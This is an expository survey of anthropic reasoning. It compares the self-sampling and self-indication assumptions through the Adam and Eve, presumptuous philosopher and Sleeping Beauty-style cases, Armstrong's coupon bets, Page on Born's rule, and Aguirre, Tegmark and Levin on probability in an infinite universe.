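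Bostrom has also shown how this reasoning can seem to let people influence chance events. In his example, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people out of billions. SSA makes that extremely improbable, so Adam can confidently expect a deer to come.

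*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives a more modern version, in which a device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 turns out to be 47. If 1,000 times as many people would ever live if the world survived, then under SSA someone alive today should be about 95 per cent confident that the number will be 47. Bostrom replies that any sound method will mislead people in sufficiently unusual circumstances, and that Adam's are extremely unusual. But the objection is that Adam's confidence would be unreasonable whether or not a deer turned up.

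The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the problem. Compare a theory on which 1,000 people ever live with one on which 100 do. Under SIA, you are ten times as likely to exist on the first theory but a tenth as likely to be among the first 100 people, so the two effects cancel exactly.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, prefer to let the reference class vary from moment to moment with what a person knows, so Adam may leave out descendants who know that they are not Adam. But suppose Adam wakes not knowing whether he is the first human being or the ten-billionth, and then finds out that he is the first. That discovery is far more probable if there are only ever two people, whatever class he would choose afterwards. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that only SIA can cancel the effect of this discovery.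 Brewer and colleagues instead accept the Doomsday reasoning, but they regard its effect as mild and think that other solid knowledge would usually outweigh it.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates that seem equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true.

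The physicist Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable. But he suggests that they shouldn't, because a theory may be less probable the larger the universe it describes. Similarly, if you wouldn't give a stranger a dollar on the promise of ten dollars tomorrow, and still wouldn't if he promised ten million, you must find the larger promise much less credible.

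Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second story, in which the rival theories agree about the size of the universe but differ on how densely observers populate it. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that the crowded theory is true. The experiment goes against him. It has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, but he started out a trillion to one in favour of the crowded theory, so he still favours it by a million to one and bets again.

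The philosopher looks foolish, but he reasons the same way as the patient who gives heads a probability of one third, with a theory of physics in place of the coin. Anyone who rejects SIA because of him also has to give up the cancellation that saved Adam from expecting a deer. The cases still differ, because the patient knows that the coin was fair and that the doctors would have woken two people after tails. The philosopher has only a rough judgement that the two theories are equally plausible, and he then multiplies the odds by a trillion. It seems reasonable to trust SIA more when a known process fixes the number of observers than when the number comes from speculation about the cosmos. But this is a reason for caution about the starting probabilities, and SIA itself treats both cases the same way.

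### When the choice of rule matters

The dispute between SSA and SIA doesn't affect an observer who knows a complete description of her world. Both rules lead her to divide her credence equally among the people she might be, as long as her reference class includes them all. In Tegmark's hospital, where every patient knows how many copies there are, both rules make each patient nearly certain that her door number is patternless. The rules also give the same answer about the even and lopsided hospitals, because those have equal numbers of patients.

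If the possible outcomes contain unequal numbers of observers, SSA and SIA can give very different probabilities for what a person will see. Suppose doctors toss a fair coin. After heads they wake one patient, whose lamp will turn red at noon, and after tails they wake 1,000 patients, whose lamps will all turn green. Every room looks the same before noon. A patient's credence in seeing red should be one half under SSA and one in 1,001 under SIA.

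The rules can also give different answers about which hospital a patient's own record favours. Suppose the even hospital makes only two copies of each sleeper, one for each digit, so that after ten nights it has 1,024 patients and the lopsided hospital has 10 billion. Under SSA, a record of seven ones in ten nights still favours the even hospital by about two to one. Under SIA, the patient compares how many people have her record in each hospital. There are 120 in the even hospital and 574 million in the lopsided one, so her record favours the lopsided hospital by about 4.8 million to one. No record could favour the even hospital under SIA, because the lopsided hospital has at least as many people with every possible record, and the numbers are equal only for ten zeros.

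Astronomers face a version of this problem when they estimate how common life is. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice estimating this from her own existence alone. She starts by giving equal probability to life arising on between one in 10 and one in 100 suitable planets, on between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and so on down the scale. They then apply Radford Neal's rule, under which she considers only how probable it is that somebody with exactly her memories exists. Like SIA, this favours universes with many observers, and Alice becomes 99.9 per cent confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. If she also treats herself as a random pick from all observers, she loses nearly all of this confidence. With a million suitable planets, she learns only that observers probably arise on at least about one in a million, which is enough for somebody to exist.

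So an astronomer who uses SIA should expect a crowded universe, but nobody has detected another civilisation. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats this apparent conflict as support for some mechanism that suppresses observers, such as the destructive "infection" it models. SIA could also be reconciled with the silence because it favours worlds with many observers *in your situation*, which includes a silent sky. You would then expect a great many civilisations spread too thinly to notice one another, like those in Bostrom and Ćirković's second story.

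The choice of rule affects whether our existence could be evidence for many worlds. Bostrom and Ćirković give an example, due to Page, of a cosmology in which an early quantum event has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of leading to a universe with observers, and otherwise leads to an empty one. Observers would almost certainly not exist if only one outcome were real, but they would be bound to exist if both were, so our existence is strong evidence for many worlds. Someone who combines SIA with quantum weights would disagree, because the total weight of observers on Everett's theory would equal the expected number of observers in a single world.

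### Armstrong's coupon

Armstrong suggests settling what people should do in these cases without deciding how confident they should be. Suppose everyone who wakes after the doctors' coin toss can spend £x on a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The patients are identical, so they know they will all make the same choice. If they all buy, one person loses £x after heads, and two people gain £(1 − x) each after tails.

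A patient who wants the total to be as large as possible expects a gain of

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 67 pence. A patient who wants the average person to do as well as possible expects

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and should pay no more than 50 pence. The only probability in either calculation is the coin's own one half. Yet the first patient acts as if she were following SIA, and the second as if she were following SSA. The question of the reference class also returns as a question of values, because the more people the average includes, the closer the second patient's top price comes to 67 pence.

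The most a selfish patient would pay depends on what being selfish means. If it means caring about one particular body, she cares about nothing in a world where that body never wakes, and her top price is 67 pence. If it means caring about whoever has her mind, she also cares about the lone patient after heads, whoever that is, and her top price is 50 pence.

This approach makes the presumptuous philosopher less alarming. He can bet at enormous odds if he wants the greatest total winnings, because a trillion philosophers like him win the bet in the larger universe for every one who loses it in the smaller universe. If he cares only about his own winnings, and about whoever has his mind, he should take the bet only at even odds. The Doomsday argument likewise becomes a peculiarity of people who care about averages. They value each pound less if humanity survives, because the average is then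 taken over more people.

This explains very well why the two sides in the Sleeping Beauty debate never persuade each other. It is also safe to use for weighing evidence, since patients with seven ones who want the best average result for their hospital will bet on the even one at about two to one, however many patients each hospital has. But it doesn't help the patient who wants to know what colour she will see at noon. Armstrong replies that probability is the wrong tool in such cases, which is close to Adlam's view that a copy's odds only reflect whom she cares about.

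### Born's rule with two observers

Quantum mechanics doesn't remove the need for a rule of this kind. Page (2010), in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, proved that the Born rule can't give an observer her odds if she has an identical copy elsewhere and doesn't know which of the two she is. Suppose that each copy is about to see a 1 or a 2, and the two results are entangled so that whenever one copy sees a 1, the other sees a 2. In outline, the proof is:

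1. In every quantum state of this kind, exactly one copy sees a 1. An observer who might be either copy can't be certain that she will see a 1, or certain that she won't.
2. The Born rule gives the probability of "I see a 1" by treating it as the "yes" answer to some fixed measurement on the whole state.
3. If both answers are possible, then one of these states makes the answer "yes" certain.
4. In that state, the Born rule would make her certain to see a 1, which step 1 rules out.

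The Born rule still gives the right odds for the copy in any particular place, but it does not provide a way to combine the odds for different places. Page describes three ways to do this. *Volume weighting* uses the expected number of times that an observation occurs. *Volume averaging* uses the expected share of places where it occurs. *Observational averaging* uses its expected share of all observations. If the doctors' coin toss were a quantum event, with one patient seeing red after heads and two seeing green after tails, volume weighting would give red one third, as SIA does, and observational averaging would give it one half, as SSA does. So knowing the exact quantum state of the universe would not settle the dispute between SIA and SSA.

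The choice also affects whether our orderly experience is surprising. If the universe lasts forever and we count all observations equally, Boltzmann brains will greatly outnumber ordinary observers, and nearly all of their experience is chaotic. In *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, Page treats this as a reason to reject theories that imply such a universe, since they make an orderly record like ours extremely improbable. This is a better response than concluding that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Volume averaging reduces the problem because late times no longer get more weight just because the universe is larger then, but if the future is endless, the calculation still needs some way to discount late times.

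### Quantum odds as shares of copies

Many versions of the standard theory of the early universe produce an infinite space that is statistically the same everywhere. Such a space contains infinitely many physicists who have prepared exactly the same experiment. Aguirre and Tegmark (2012), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, think that these copies might explain the Born rule. Suppose the Born rule gives each physicist a probability p of seeing red.

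Begin with N copies. The quantum state of all the experiments together is a combination of 2ᴺ patterns of red and green. The Born rule gives each pattern a probability, and a physicist who doesn't know which copy she is can use the share of reds in the pattern as her own chance of red. Adding up over all the patterns gives

Σ (probability that n copies see red) × n/N = p

So the Born rule for the whole collection, together with the indifference principle, gives back the Born rule for a single physicist.

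Now let N grow. Aguirre and Tegmark look at the patterns in which the share of reds differs from p by more than some small amount ε, and show that their total weight is at most

2e^(−2ε²N)

With a billion copies, the patterns in which the share of physicists who see red differs from p by more than a tenth of a percentage point have a total weight of less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. With infinitely many copies, their total weight is zero. Aguirre and Tegmark assume that two quantum states are the same if they differ only by a part of zero weight, so they discard these patterns. In every remaining branch, a share p of the physicists see red. These branches are so alike that a physicist could not work out which one she was on from any finite amount of data, so it no longer matters whether the wave function collapses. She is uncertain about which of the infinitely many physicists she is.

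This view removes the counting problem in Everett's theory, since the physicists who see the wrong frequencies are no longer a majority. It also avoids Albert's complaint that the uncertainty comes too late, because the copies are already separate people in separate places before the experiment begins.

The weak point is the reason for discarding patterns with the wrong frequencies. With infinitely many copies, every individual pattern has zero weight, including those with the right frequencies. Aguirre and Tegmark acknowledge this and say that we must therefore consider patterns in groups. The group with the right frequencies has a total weight of 1, and the rest have 0. But Wallace and Hsu's objection that Everett's dismissal of maverick branches is circular could also be raised here. Aguirre and Tegmark also admit a chicken-and-egg problem, since quantum events probably helped to create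 the infinite space that is supposed to explain quantum probability.

### No random place in infinite space

Their proposal also assumes that an observer can be a random member of an infinite collection. Levin (2025), in *Assumptions of randomness in cosmology models*, points out that infinite space has no uniform probability distribution, so nobody can pick a place in it with every place equally likely. The endless copies of Delahaye's traveller raise the same problem, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

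SSA and SIA both have trouble here. SIA fails as soon as the expected number of observers is infinite, and SSA needs shares, which an infinite collection doesn't have until we put it in some order. If infinitely many physicists see red and infinitely many see green, we can list them as red, green, red, green and get a share of one half, or as red, green, green, red, green, green and get one third. Aguirre and Tegmark count the physicists inside larger and larger spheres, which gives the same share wherever the sphere is centred. That is the natural way to count things in space, but it is still a choice, and it doesn't follow that an observer's credence should equal the share. (Armstrong's method can manage without these shares, provided that people's values have an upper limit or they have only finitely many options.)

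Levin proposes that a theory begin with the observer and build the universe around her at random, instead of building an infinite universe and then looking for a random place to put her. Mathematicians call a space with one point marked in this way a *pointed space*. This approach excludes worlds without observers before anyone calculates a probability, and nobody has to choose a place at random. The theory must, however, construct the observer's past as well as her future, and state which events are random. Levin notes that Laplace could have treated the particles' starting positions and speeds as random, or their positions at the start and at the end, and that different choices lead to quite different predictions.

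If Levin's approach works, the observer would have only ordinary uncertainty about which pointed universe is the actual one. A description of a pointed universe includes the mark that shows where she is, information missing from any ordinary description available to Lewis's two gods. Someone with the full description would know what she was about to see, even if the universe contained endless copies of her. The odds of each pointed universe would come from the theory's assumptions about how to build a universe around her.
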